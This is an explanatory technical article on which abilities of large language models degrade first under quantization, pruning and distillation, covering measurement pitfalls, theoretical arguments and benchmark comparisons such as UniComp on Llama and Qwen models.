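# Which language model abilities degrade first under quantization, pruning and distillation

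## How compression changes a model and how the damage is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Its parameters, also called weights, store what it learned in training. They are billions of numbers that the network multiplies with its input in each layer. A computer has to hold these numbers in memory to run the model at a useful speed, so the size of the file largely determines who can run it and on what hardware.

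Compression means any method that makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, pruning deletes some of those numbers or larger parts of the network, and distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Developers release compressed versions of their own models, hosting companies serve compressed models, and anyone can compress an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. Scores on common benchmarks often hardly change, but abilities that those benchmarks miss can decline much more. The order in which abilities degrade depends on the method, the model and how the loss is measured.

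### Precision and file size

Most developers release their models in BF16, a number format that spends 16 bits, or two bytes, on each parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore takes 27 × 2 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. The 8-bit formats, FP8 and INT8, halve that to 27 GB, and INT4, at half a byte per parameter, brings it down to 13.5 GB. (FP8 is a floating-point format, with its possible values crowded near zero; INT8 and INT4 are evenly spaced whole numbers with a scale factor on the side.)

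Actual file sizes are close to these calculated sizes. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) lists Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at 54 GB in 16 bits and 14.1 GB in 4 bits. The scale factors account for at least some of the excess over the calculated 13.5 GB. The 4-bit version fits in the 24 GB of memory on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, but an 8-bit version would not, which partly explains why so much research concerns 4 bits.

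Papers use shorthand labels for what they have quantized. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it runs, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. A running model also keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate values from all earlier tokens for use in producing the next one. Studies that also quantize this cache to 4 bits add KV4 to the label. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the memory table in Google's documentation for its Gemma 4 models leaves it out, so a long document can need considerably more memory than the table lists.

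### Quantization

Basic quantization works on small groups of weights. Each group gets a step size, which *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines as Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1), where max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring sign, and N is the number of bits. The computer divides each weight by Δ, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by Δ.

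A 4-bit weight can take 16 whole-number values, from −8 to 7. Suppose a group has four weights: −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. The step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the step gives −8, 3.3, 1.2 and 0.4, which are rounded and stored as −8, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying back gives −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the smallest weight has become zero. If the first weight were −3.20 instead of −0.80, the step would grow to 0.40 and the other three would come back as 0.40, 0 and 0. Because one outlier makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, tools keep the groups small (128 weights in many of Lin and colleagues' tests). At 8 bits, the original group would have a step of 0.00625, and the errors would be tiny.

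A rounding error in a weight matters more when the network multiplies that weight by a large input. Lin and colleagues found that quantizing OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits raised its perplexity (a score for next-token prediction in which lower is better) from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest inputs in 16 bits brought it back down to 11.39, but keeping the 1% with the largest weights barely helped (22.37). Their method, AWQ, gets nearly the same benefit without mixing formats. It scales the important weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match, which makes the rounding error on them relatively smaller.

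GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), the other widely used method, compensates for rounding errors after making them. It rounds a layer's weights column by column, and after each column it adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to keep the layer's output close to the original. If two inputs are nearly always equal and rounding lowers the first input's weight by 0.03, adding 0.03 to the second input's weight cancels the error. Plain rounding had worked at 8 bits per weight but failed below that. GPTQ compressed a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one graphics processor.

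Both methods need calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model to find which inputs are large or vary together. Text unlike the sample has no influence on what the methods protect. Lin and colleagues, who developed a competing method, argue that GPTQ can fit its sample too closely. A third common format, BNB-nf4, uses no calibration data and spaces its 16 levels unevenly to suit the typical distribution of weights.

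All of these are post-training quantization, which converts a finished model to lower precision without further training. Quantization-aware training simulates the low precision during training so that the weights adapt to it. Yvinec and Culliton describe about 5,000 extra training steps for Gemma 3, with the unquantized model's probabilities as the target, and report that this reduced the increase in perplexity at 4 bits by 54%. Precision can also vary within one file. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a format for phones that uses 2 bits in some parts and keeps what it calls the core reasoning layers at higher precision. Two files that are both described as 4-bit can therefore behave differently.

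### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. The obvious method, removing the weights smallest in magnitude, works poorly on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found that it preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B only up to 10% sparsity and that the model collapsed beyond 30%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use a sum of two terms to show why a weight's size alone is a poor guide to which weights to remove. Suppose one weight is 0.2 and its input is usually around 50, while another weight is 0.9 and its input is around 1. The first contributes 10 to the output and the second contributes 0.9, so removing the smaller weight would change the output more. Large language models do have a few inputs about 100 times the usual size. Their method, Wanda,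 therefore runs 128 passages of web text through the model and scores each weight as its size times the norm (the overall magnitude) of the inputs it received. For each output, it ranks the weights that feed it and sets the lowest half, or whatever share the user wants, to zero, without retraining. SparseGPT adds a repair step much like GPTQ's, adjusting the surviving weights to make up for each one it removes.

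Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and measured its average score on seven tasks. The score fell from 59.99% to 46.94% when they removed the smallest weights, to 54.21% with the pruning method Wanda and to 54.94% with another method, SparseGPT. The 65-billion-parameter version lost only 0.3 points with Wanda. Frantar and Alistarh also found that larger models tolerate pruning better.

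Setting scattered weights to zero does not by itself make a model smaller or faster. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP* (2026), a comparison of seven compression techniques, list the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 14.96 GB both before pruning and after half its weights were set to zero, because an ordinary file uses as many bits for a zero as for any other number. Quantization reduced the same model to 8.50 GB at 8 bits and 5.40 GB at 4 bits. Some graphics processors run faster if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern called 2:4, but this restriction lowers accuracy more than unrestricted pruning does. Structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, is certain to shrink the file but does the most harm, so developers nearly always retrain the model afterwards.

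### Distillation

Distillation uses the information in the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photo of a BMW. A good classifier will rate "garbage truck" as very unlikely, but still far more likely than "carrot". A student network trained to match all of these probabilities learns more from each photo than one trained only on the correct label.

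The small probabilities are often too close to zero for the student to learn much from, so Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. Raw scores of 10, 5 and 0 become 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing at the normal temperature of 1, and about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 5. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on its own and 74 when trained with the large one as teacher. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single number in the student, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned about 3s only from the probability of 3 that the teacher assigned to other digits.

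The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, over billions of tokens of text. Often the student is a pruned copy of the teacher. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 from 8 billion parameters to about 4.5 billion, making one version with narrower layers and another with 16 of the 32 layers removed. They then retrained each version on 94 billion tokens. Because they did not have Meta's training data, they first fine-tuned the teacher on their own data.

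People also use "distillation" more loosely to mean training an existing smaller model on text that a bigger one wrote. Von Rad and colleagues exclude students that had their own separate pretraining, which is right for their purpose. Such a student never contained the teacher's abilities, so a gap between the two is not quite a loss of ability.

### Two ways to state a loss

Retention is the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. If a score drops from 80% to 60%, the model has lost 20 percentage points and its retention is 75%. Ranking abilities by points lost can give a different order than ranking them by retention. The table shows what von Rad and colleagues measured on the Llama 3.1 student that lost half its layers.

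| Test | Original (%) | Compressed (%) | Points lost | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths, written answer) | 76.80 | 29.95 | 46.85 | 39 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths, written answer) | 30.20 | 5.60 | 24.60 | 19 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, four options) | 33.33 | 27.78 | 5.55 | 83 |

By points, school maths suffered nearly twice as much as competition maths. By share, competition maths suffered more.

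Retention on GPQA-Diamond looks high either way, but mostly because of a floor effect. Blind guessing among four options scores 25%, and the original model scored only about 8 points above that, so it had little to lose. A compressed model that had lost all its graduate science would still show 75% retention. Counting only the part of the score above 25%, the student kept about a third, in line with the two maths tests. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the result to the multiple-choice format, but their combined reasoning score of 47 for this student still includes the 83 from GPQA-Diamond. Without it, the score would be 29. The same correction matters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that nearly every compression paper reports. Wanda with the 2:4 pattern lowered the same Llama model's score from 61.38% to 27.57%, which is 45% retention of the raw score but about 7% of the part above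 guessing.

Choosing among supplied answers is a different task from producing one. In a four-option multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the three wrong ones. To write out a solution or answer a closed-book question (one with no supporting text), it has to generate the answer itself, sometimes over hundreds of tokens, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. A paper's finding that compression preserved "knowledge" may therefore mean only that the model can still recognize correct answers, not that it can recall them.

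Multiple-choice scores also hide damage when new errors and lucky corrections cancel out. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and compression changes 3% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 21 correct answers, but about a third of the 60 changed wrong answers land on the right option by luck, which gains 20. The score moves from 70.0% to 69.9%, although 81 answers are different. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls the switches between right and wrong "flips" and attributes the balance to the margin, the gap between the model's top choice and the runner-up. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so a small disturbance changes them more often.

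Small differences are somewhat suspect for the same reason. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) lists published scores for quantized models as changes from BF16, and one AWQ model's results range from a loss of 4.17 points to a gain of 6.10. The gain is unlikely to be a real improvement, since quantization removed three quarters of the bits.

### What "degrades first" can mean

An ability can degrade first by starting to fail at the mildest compression, by losing the most points at a fixed level of compression, or by losing the largest share of its original score at that level. These definitions can pick different abilities. For example, one ability might lose two points at 8 bits and no more at lower precision, while another is unaffected at 8 bits but collapses at 3. The first ability starts to fail at milder compression, but the second loses more at 3 bits.

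A study can show which abilities degrade at the mildest compression only if it compresses the same model to several degrees, and many studies do not. Von Rad and colleagues, for instance, test AWQ and GPTQ only at 4 bits, so their results rank the losses at that level but do not show which losses appeared at higher precision.

### Early findings on rare and atypical examples

Average accuracy can hide uneven losses. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers, training 30 copies at every level of sparsity to separate the effects of pruning from random variation between training runs. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, from 76.68% to 72.60%. Accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than on the rest, and the losses were concentrated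 in fewer classes than the gains. About 50 classes would pass their significance threshold by chance, and 58 did after conversion to 16-bit numbers, which should change almost nothing. One form of 8-bit quantization therefore had a modest effect, with 119 classes passing. After pruning 70% of the weights, a roughly similar saving, 372 passed.

They also identified the images on which the pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, about a tenth of the test set at 90% sparsity. The unpruned networks also did badly on these images, classifying 39.81% correctly. In a study of a sample, 85 people judged that 43.55% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the other images. A fifth of the images the networks disagreed on had a wrong or inadequate label.

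Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a network to spot blond hair in photos of celebrities. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the network wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.54%, against 6.32% for women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photos and blond women 14%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression preserves average accuracy at the expense of rare attributes. That reading is fair, but it relies on relative changes. In absolute terms, the rate of men wrongly labelled as blond rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The rate of missed blonds rose more for women (40.30%) than for men (8.41%), which is another floor effect, because the unpruned network already missed 62.65% of the blond men.

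Later work on text suggests that an input's difficulty matters at least as much as its rarity. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, pruned two small language models of an older type and found that most of the damage fell on texts where the pruned and unpruned versions disagreed. Those texts were longer and harder to read, and they came from both common and rare classes. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar result for 4-bit GPTQ, where the loss fell disproportionately on items the full model was already unsure about. Some of the disagreement is chance, though. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that 8-bit image models that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1% of their decisions, and that two versions of the same model, calibrated on different random samples, disagreed with each other about as often.

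## What theory predicts about the order of loss

There are four arguments for why compression would damage some abilities before others. They are based on how much information the weights have to hold, how narrowly the model prefers one output over another, how errors build up over long outputs, and how much text the model was trained on. Each depends on assumptions that can fail, and they lead to conflicting predictions about whether reasoning holds up better than factual recall.

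### Storage

If a model's weights are nearly full, shrinking them should destroy facts before skills. A model can multiply 17 by 24 with the same procedure it uses for every other multiplication, but it can't work out the year a particular museum opened, so its weights must store that year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), the paper behind a trivia benchmark, estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, because it could plausibly be any of about 500 years. Better training can fit reasoning, parsing and instruction-following into fewer parameters, but it can't do the same for such facts.

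To measure how much knowledge a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies. They picked each person's birth date, university and employer at random so that they could count the information in bits. For example, 12 months, 28 days and 200 years make 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date holds about 16 bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter whatever their size, or one birth date for every eight parameters. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

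Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random token sequences and found that they memorized about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured memorization as the number of bits the model saves when encoding its training data. Training in 32-bit precision instead of BF16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits did not store training data.

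For a model with 27 billion parameters, these estimates give between 27 × 2 / 8 = 6.75 GB and about 12 GB of memorized content. The 4-bit file is 13.5 GB, which is just enough room for the high estimate of memorized content. The 2-bit file is 6.75 GB, which leaves no room for grammar or skills even on the low estimate. The same reasoning applies to pruning and distillation, since a student with half the parameters has half the room.

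This calculation is only suggestive. Both estimates come from small models trained on random data until they could memorize no more, and nobody knows how close real models are to that limit. Morris and colleagues found that models training on real text replaced memorized passages with general patterns once they reached capacity. The capacity per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a 2026 paper, repeated this kind of random-data test and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, which would be under 3 GB for the same model.

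A quantized model can lose facts even when its file is large enough to hold them, because rounding doesn't repack information. When Allen-Zhu and Li converted their full models to 8 bits, capacity did not change. Converting them to 4 bits with GPTQ cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, a loss of about two thirds, even though 4 bits could have held the facts twice over. They suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantization during training. That carries its own risks. *Linger and Lose* (2026) describes knowledge collapse in small low-bit models that trained on 2.25 bits of facts per parameter. The most extreme used ternary weights, which can take only three values and so hold at most log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits each.

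Removing layers should destroy more knowledge than the number of layers removed suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when a model is storing nearly as much knowledge as it can, dropping its last layer could destroy much more than that layer's share. They compare the way the layers store knowledge to a combination lock.

The ceiling is arithmetic, so no experiment can refute it. The claim that facts go first would be wrong if reasoning collapsed at a compression level that left rare facts intact, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Stratified Knowledge in Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) fitted a law in which memorized knowledge is more sensitive to precision than the ability to use knowledge. A larger study from the same group, *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), found that the two declined together.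 When quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, Llama-3-8B kept 58% of its above-chance score on knowledge tests, 60% on reasoning tests and 85% on commonsense tests.

### Margins

Rounding the weights changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the top token leads the runner-up by a margin m, and rounding changes that margin by an amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. The top choice changes when rounding reduces the margin by more than m, which happens with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

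With s = 0.5, a margin of 3 is six standard deviations, and the choice changes about once in a billion times. It changes 2.3% of the time at a margin of 1 and 27% at a margin of 0.3. If harsher compression doubles s to 1, the choice changes 0.1% of the time at a margin of 3, 16% at a margin of 1 and 38% at a margin of 0.3. Decisions should therefore change in order of their margins, with uncertain ones changing under mild compression and confident ones changing only when the noise is large enough relative to their margins.

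The formula works well for models that output a single score. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested it on 4-bit reward models, which score answers so that software can pick the better one. They estimated s from half of a set of answer pairs and used it to predict which decisions would change in the other half. In every combination of model and method, at least 89% of the changed decisions were on pairs with a margin below 2s. The formula also explains why small models are more fragile. A quarter of the decisions of a model with 0.6 billion parameters had margins below 2s, compared with 7% for a model with 8 billion.

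However, the formula overestimated the number of changes in all 30 combinations, usually by 20 to 45%. It did worse on ordinary language models that were judging which of two answers was better. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Some of the decisions that changed had margins of 3s to 5s, where a bell curve allows almost no changes. For such models, the noise evidently produces large disturbances more often than the formula assumes.

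Two other papers support the basic theory. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers language models that write many tokens at once. Tokens with a margin below 0.1 changed about half the time at 4 bits, as expected when the margin is close to zero. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that changes depend mainly on the margin and hardly at all on how much error has built up inside the network.

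Compression methods that disturb a model's probabilities by the same amount seem to change about the same number of tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 altered copies of 19 models, including quantized copies, pruned copies and copies with layers removed. Compression raised small margins between the top two tokens as often as it lowered them. At equal divergence from the original, the methods changed nearly the same number of next-token choices, though layer removal changed about 6% fewer than the rest. Quantization to 2 bits changed 94 to 100% of choices. Felicio warns that a changed choice doesn't necessarily mean lost accuracy, so two methods that change equally many tokens can still harm different abilities. The argument also doesn't apply directly to distillation, because a separately trained student is not a noisy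 copy of its teacher.

Margins predict the early loss of rare facts only if we also assume that facts the model seldom saw in training have small margins. *QuantiBias* (2026) similarly argues that behaviours rarely reinforced in training leave a weak signal in the weights, and that lower precision removes weak signals first. The paper acknowledges that real quantizers do not discard the weakest signals this neatly and that the link between training frequency and signal strength is an assumption.

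The evidence for that premise is incomplete. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) measures how many more exposures a model needs to learn a fact when its pretraining runs in a 4-bit format. The model needed 1.30 times as many exposures for facts seen twice and no extra exposures for facts seen 64 times. However, this result concerns learning, not the compression of a finished model. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) is more relevant. It found that the facts a model lost most often when its activations were quantized were those that few other models knew.

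That pattern remained after they accounted for the probability the model had originally given its answer, which counts against the simple version of the argument. Apparently a model can state a fact confidently and still store it in a fragile way. Rarity may not be the cause either. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) studies features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a concept. The best single predictor of whether a feature survived rounding was how strongly it activated at its peak. With other properties held constant, rarer features survived slightly better. The most defensible reading is that weakly stored content is lost first, and that rare facts are often, but not always, weakly stored.

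Noise also differs between tasks within one model. Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the signal-to-noise ratio in each part of the network into three terms: the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, the strength of the task's signal, and how strongly the task's activations excite the errors. For a given file, the first term is the same for every task but the other two vary, so the same rounding can hurt mathematics more than commonsense questions. The margin argument would be weaker if high-margin decisions changed as often as low-margin ones, or if margins on a task failed to predict which of its answers change. The judge models already partly show the first pattern.

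### Accumulation

Small increases in error rate matter more on long tasks because the model has more chances to fail. If a model gets each step right 99.99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 1,000 steps with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 37%. On a benchmark of single steps, the two models would differ by only 0.09 points, which is too little for most tests to detect. On this argument, long chains of thought and long agent tasks should degrade at compression levels where accuracy on short questions appears unchanged.

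The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that every failure is fatal, but neither is quite true. If the model at 99.9% corrects half its mistakes, it finishes 61% of the time, and if it corrects nine in ten, the rate returns to 90%. Compression that weakens a model's ability to detect mistakes could therefore do as much harm as compression that causes more of them. The rate of changed tokens also differs from the rate of failed steps, because many changes are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore".

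Whether an error grows or shrinks after it enters the text depends on the model. If each step multiplies the error it inherits by 1.2, the error grows 38-fold over 20 steps, whereas a factor of 0.8 shrinks it to about 1% of its original size. Even if every step adds a new error of the same size, a factor of 0.8 keeps the total below five times that size, however long the chain. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) derive a general bound of this kind in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*. Their amplification factor comes from the Jacobians, matrices that record how much each output shifts when an earlier step shifts slightly. For each path from an early step to the last one, they multiply the largest stretch of each matrix along the path, then add up the results for all paths.

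They then fine-tuned small language models to carry out graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest path, step by step. Over six steps, the extra loss from the models' own mistakes grew sharply, and the bound grew exponentially. The bound was loose, at about 8 times the actual loss for a Qwen model and 100,000 to a million times for Llama and Gemma models. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a simple regression task so that errors shrink at every step and longer chains give better answers. Quantization-aware training combined with shorter chains of thought reduced the amplification factor by 3 to 8 times. This suggests that low precision does not always harm long reasoning if the model trains with it.

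*STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where errors can build up directly. Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model rewrites after every token. If the state is stored in low precision, each rewrite rounds it again. The paper proves that, under conditions these models are built to meet, the update itself cannot enlarge an old error. Old errors shrink as the model forgets, but they last longer in parts of the state with longer memories. In Qwen3.8-27B, the parts with the longest memories accumulated the most error.

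Storing the state in plain 8-bit form cut the model's average score on seven reasoning and coding tests from 80.6% to 71.9%, and 6 bits cut it to 45.0%. Giving more bits to long-lived memories, along with better scaling, restored the average to 80.6% at about 6 bits. The proof covers only identical inputs. Once a rounding error changes a generated token, the input to every later step differs and the guarantee no longer applies.

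Errors can also grow from layer to layer while a network computes a single token. In the same 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues found that layers can shrink, preserve or amplify errors from earlier layers, and that larger models amplify them less. The accumulation argument would be refuted for a given model if, with steps of equal difficulty, the compressed model kept the same share of its score on long tasks as on short ones. Reasoning may survive compression in short derivations, as the storage argument implies, and still break down easily over long chains.

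### Training data

The remaining argument is about which models lose abilities early. In training, a model lowers its loss, a number that measures how little probability it gave to the correct next token. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and measured how much the loss rose after quantization. They fitted the increase as

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

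where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after quantization, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Because a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as bits fall. Their intuition is that a model with more training has packed more information into each weight, so the same rounding destroys more. Past a certain point, extra training data makes the quantized model worse even while it improves the original.

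*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (copies of models saved at different stages of training). In its formula, doubling the training data increases the damage from quantization by 44%, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it almost fivefold. The table gives the predicted amount of training, in trillions of tokens, at which quantization raises the loss by 0.2. That increase cuts the probability of the correct token by nearly a fifth on average.

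| Parameters | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.003 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 70 billion | 0.007 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 405 billion | 0.015 | 2.6 | 48.5 |

These are large extrapolations, since the checkpoints behind the main fit had seen at most 206 billion tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts that its loss will rise by about 0.4 at 4 bits, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by a third. Zhou and colleagues found that the model kept 90 to 98% of its margin over random guessing on benchmarks at 4 bits, depending on the method. Loss and benchmark accuracy are different measures, but a rise in loss that large ought to have lowered the scores more.

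Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the earlier studies misidentified the cause of quantization damage. They tracked this damage during the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early, stayed roughly flat for about 10 trillion tokens, and jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In their own experiments, a model with 160 million parameters suffered similar damage whether it trained on 10 billion or 100 billion tokens, as long as the learning rate fell at the end. A smaller model still suffered slightly more damage with more data, so the amount of data may have some effect.

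The explanation in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* fits this result too. Late in training, the weights barely move between checkpoints, so rounding pushes them outside the range in which the model has recently worked. A low learning rate would also keep the weights from moving much. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that a later stage of SmolLM3's training, on long texts, reduced the damage at 3 bits, while another, meant to add general reasoning skills, increased it. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produced a model that was less fragile than any one of them.

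For models that train in low precision from the start, Kumar and colleagues offer a prediction that does bear on abilities. Fewer bits act like fewer parameters: the effective size is N × (1 − e^(−P/c)), with a different fitted constant c. Three follow-ups from 2026 refine this idea:

- *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a similar rule to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters.
- *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical setting, that integer rounding shrinks the effective model while floating-point rounding preserves its size. Both act as if the model had seen less data.
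- *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) separates rounding in the model itself, which limits what it can represent, from rounding in the calculation of weight updates, which only makes training less effective.

If lowering a model's precision amounts to making it smaller, the model should first lose the abilities that small models in the same family lack, such as recall of rare facts. A direct test would compare a low-precision model with a smaller 16-bit model that has the same loss. If the two failed at different tasks, effective size would predict the total damage but not the order in which abilities are lost.

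## Broad benchmark suites run before and after compression

Theory leaves open whether a compressed model loses facts or reasoning first. Researchers can test this directly by compressing one model several ways and running the same tests on every copy. Two suites from 2026, UniComp and ACE-Compression, do this on a large scale. UniComp's results seem to show knowledge surviving and reasoning collapsing, but part of that contrast comes from how the tests score guesses.

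### UniComp's knowledge and reasoning scores

Von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They pruned half the weights with Wanda and SparseGPT. They quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, and to 8 bits with SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights. They also tested distilled students that other groups had released. Their knowledge score is the average retention on six multiple-choice tests, and their reasoning score is the average retention on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The table gives their Llama results, with test scores in percent correct. The pruned models shown were not restricted to the 2:4 pattern.

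| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Knowledge score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.38 | 76.80 | 30.20 | 100 | 100 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 58.80 | 73.11 | 24.04 | 97 | 88 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.22 | 73.31 | 22.00 | 100 | 87 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.36 | 71.57 | 19.80 | 100 | 81 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 48.33 | 36.92 | 8.40 | 86 | 48 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 40.59 | 19.48 | 7.60 | 84 | 40 |
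| Minitron-Width, distilled | 58.00 | 51.63 | 12.40 | 95 | 61 |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 60.87 | 29.95 | 5.60 | 92 | 47 |

Von Rad and colleagues call this pattern a knowledge bias. It is real, but the two scores exaggerate it. Three of the six "knowledge" tests (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande) measure common sense, and a model can gain points on all six by guessing, since PIQA and WinoGrande have two options per question and the others usually have four. If we count only the part of each score above chance, the Wanda copy kept 87% of the original's result on WinoGrande and 85% on PIQA, but 43% on MMLU, the broadest test of academic knowledge. It kept 25% on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a number and a guess almost never succeeds. The gap between 43 on MMLU and 25 on GSM8K is much smaller than the gap between 84 and 40.

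Four-bit GPTQ left Llama's MMLU score unchanged but cut its MATH-500 score by a third. The 95% confidence intervals for the 500 questions in MATH-500 are 26.3% to 34.4% for the original and 16.5% to 23.5% for the GPTQ copy, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Qwen-2.5-7B barely changed under the same method, going from 86.66% to 86.58% on GSM8K and from 75.6% to 72.6% on MATH-500. Llama solved far fewer of these problems before compression. If it also had smaller margins on the ones it solved, the margin argument could explain the difference, but von Rad and colleagues did not measure margins.

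Some of the smaller losses mean little. GPTQ lowered Llama's score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, to 89% of the original, but that drop amounts to nine of the test's 300 prompts.

### Points and retention on the two maths tests

The student with half its layers removed lost more points on school maths than on competition maths, but it lost a larger share of its competition maths score. Not all of the other compressed copies show this pattern.

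| Compressed model | GSM8K, points lost | MATH-500, points lost | GSM8K, retention | MATH-500, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda 50% | 57.3 | 22.6 | 25% | 25% |
| Llama, GPTQ 4-bit | 5.2 | 10.4 | 93% | 66% |
| Llama, Minitron-Width | 25.2 | 17.8 | 67% | 41% |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 22.4 | 59.8 | 74% | 21% |

After pruning with Wanda, Llama lost two and a half times as many points on school maths as on competition maths, but it kept the same share of its original score on both, because it had started at 77% on school maths and 30% on competition maths. Qwen started at 87% and 76%, and the student lost much more on the harder competition problems, both in points and as a share of the original score.

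### The distilled students

The Minitron students are two half-size versions of Llama made by Sreenivas and colleagues. Minitron-Depth, which has fewer layers, scored within a point of the original on MMLU but solved fewer than half as many GSM8K problems, so its MMLU score alone doesn't reflect the loss. Both students kept less than half of Llama's instruction-following score, which is worse than any quantized copy.

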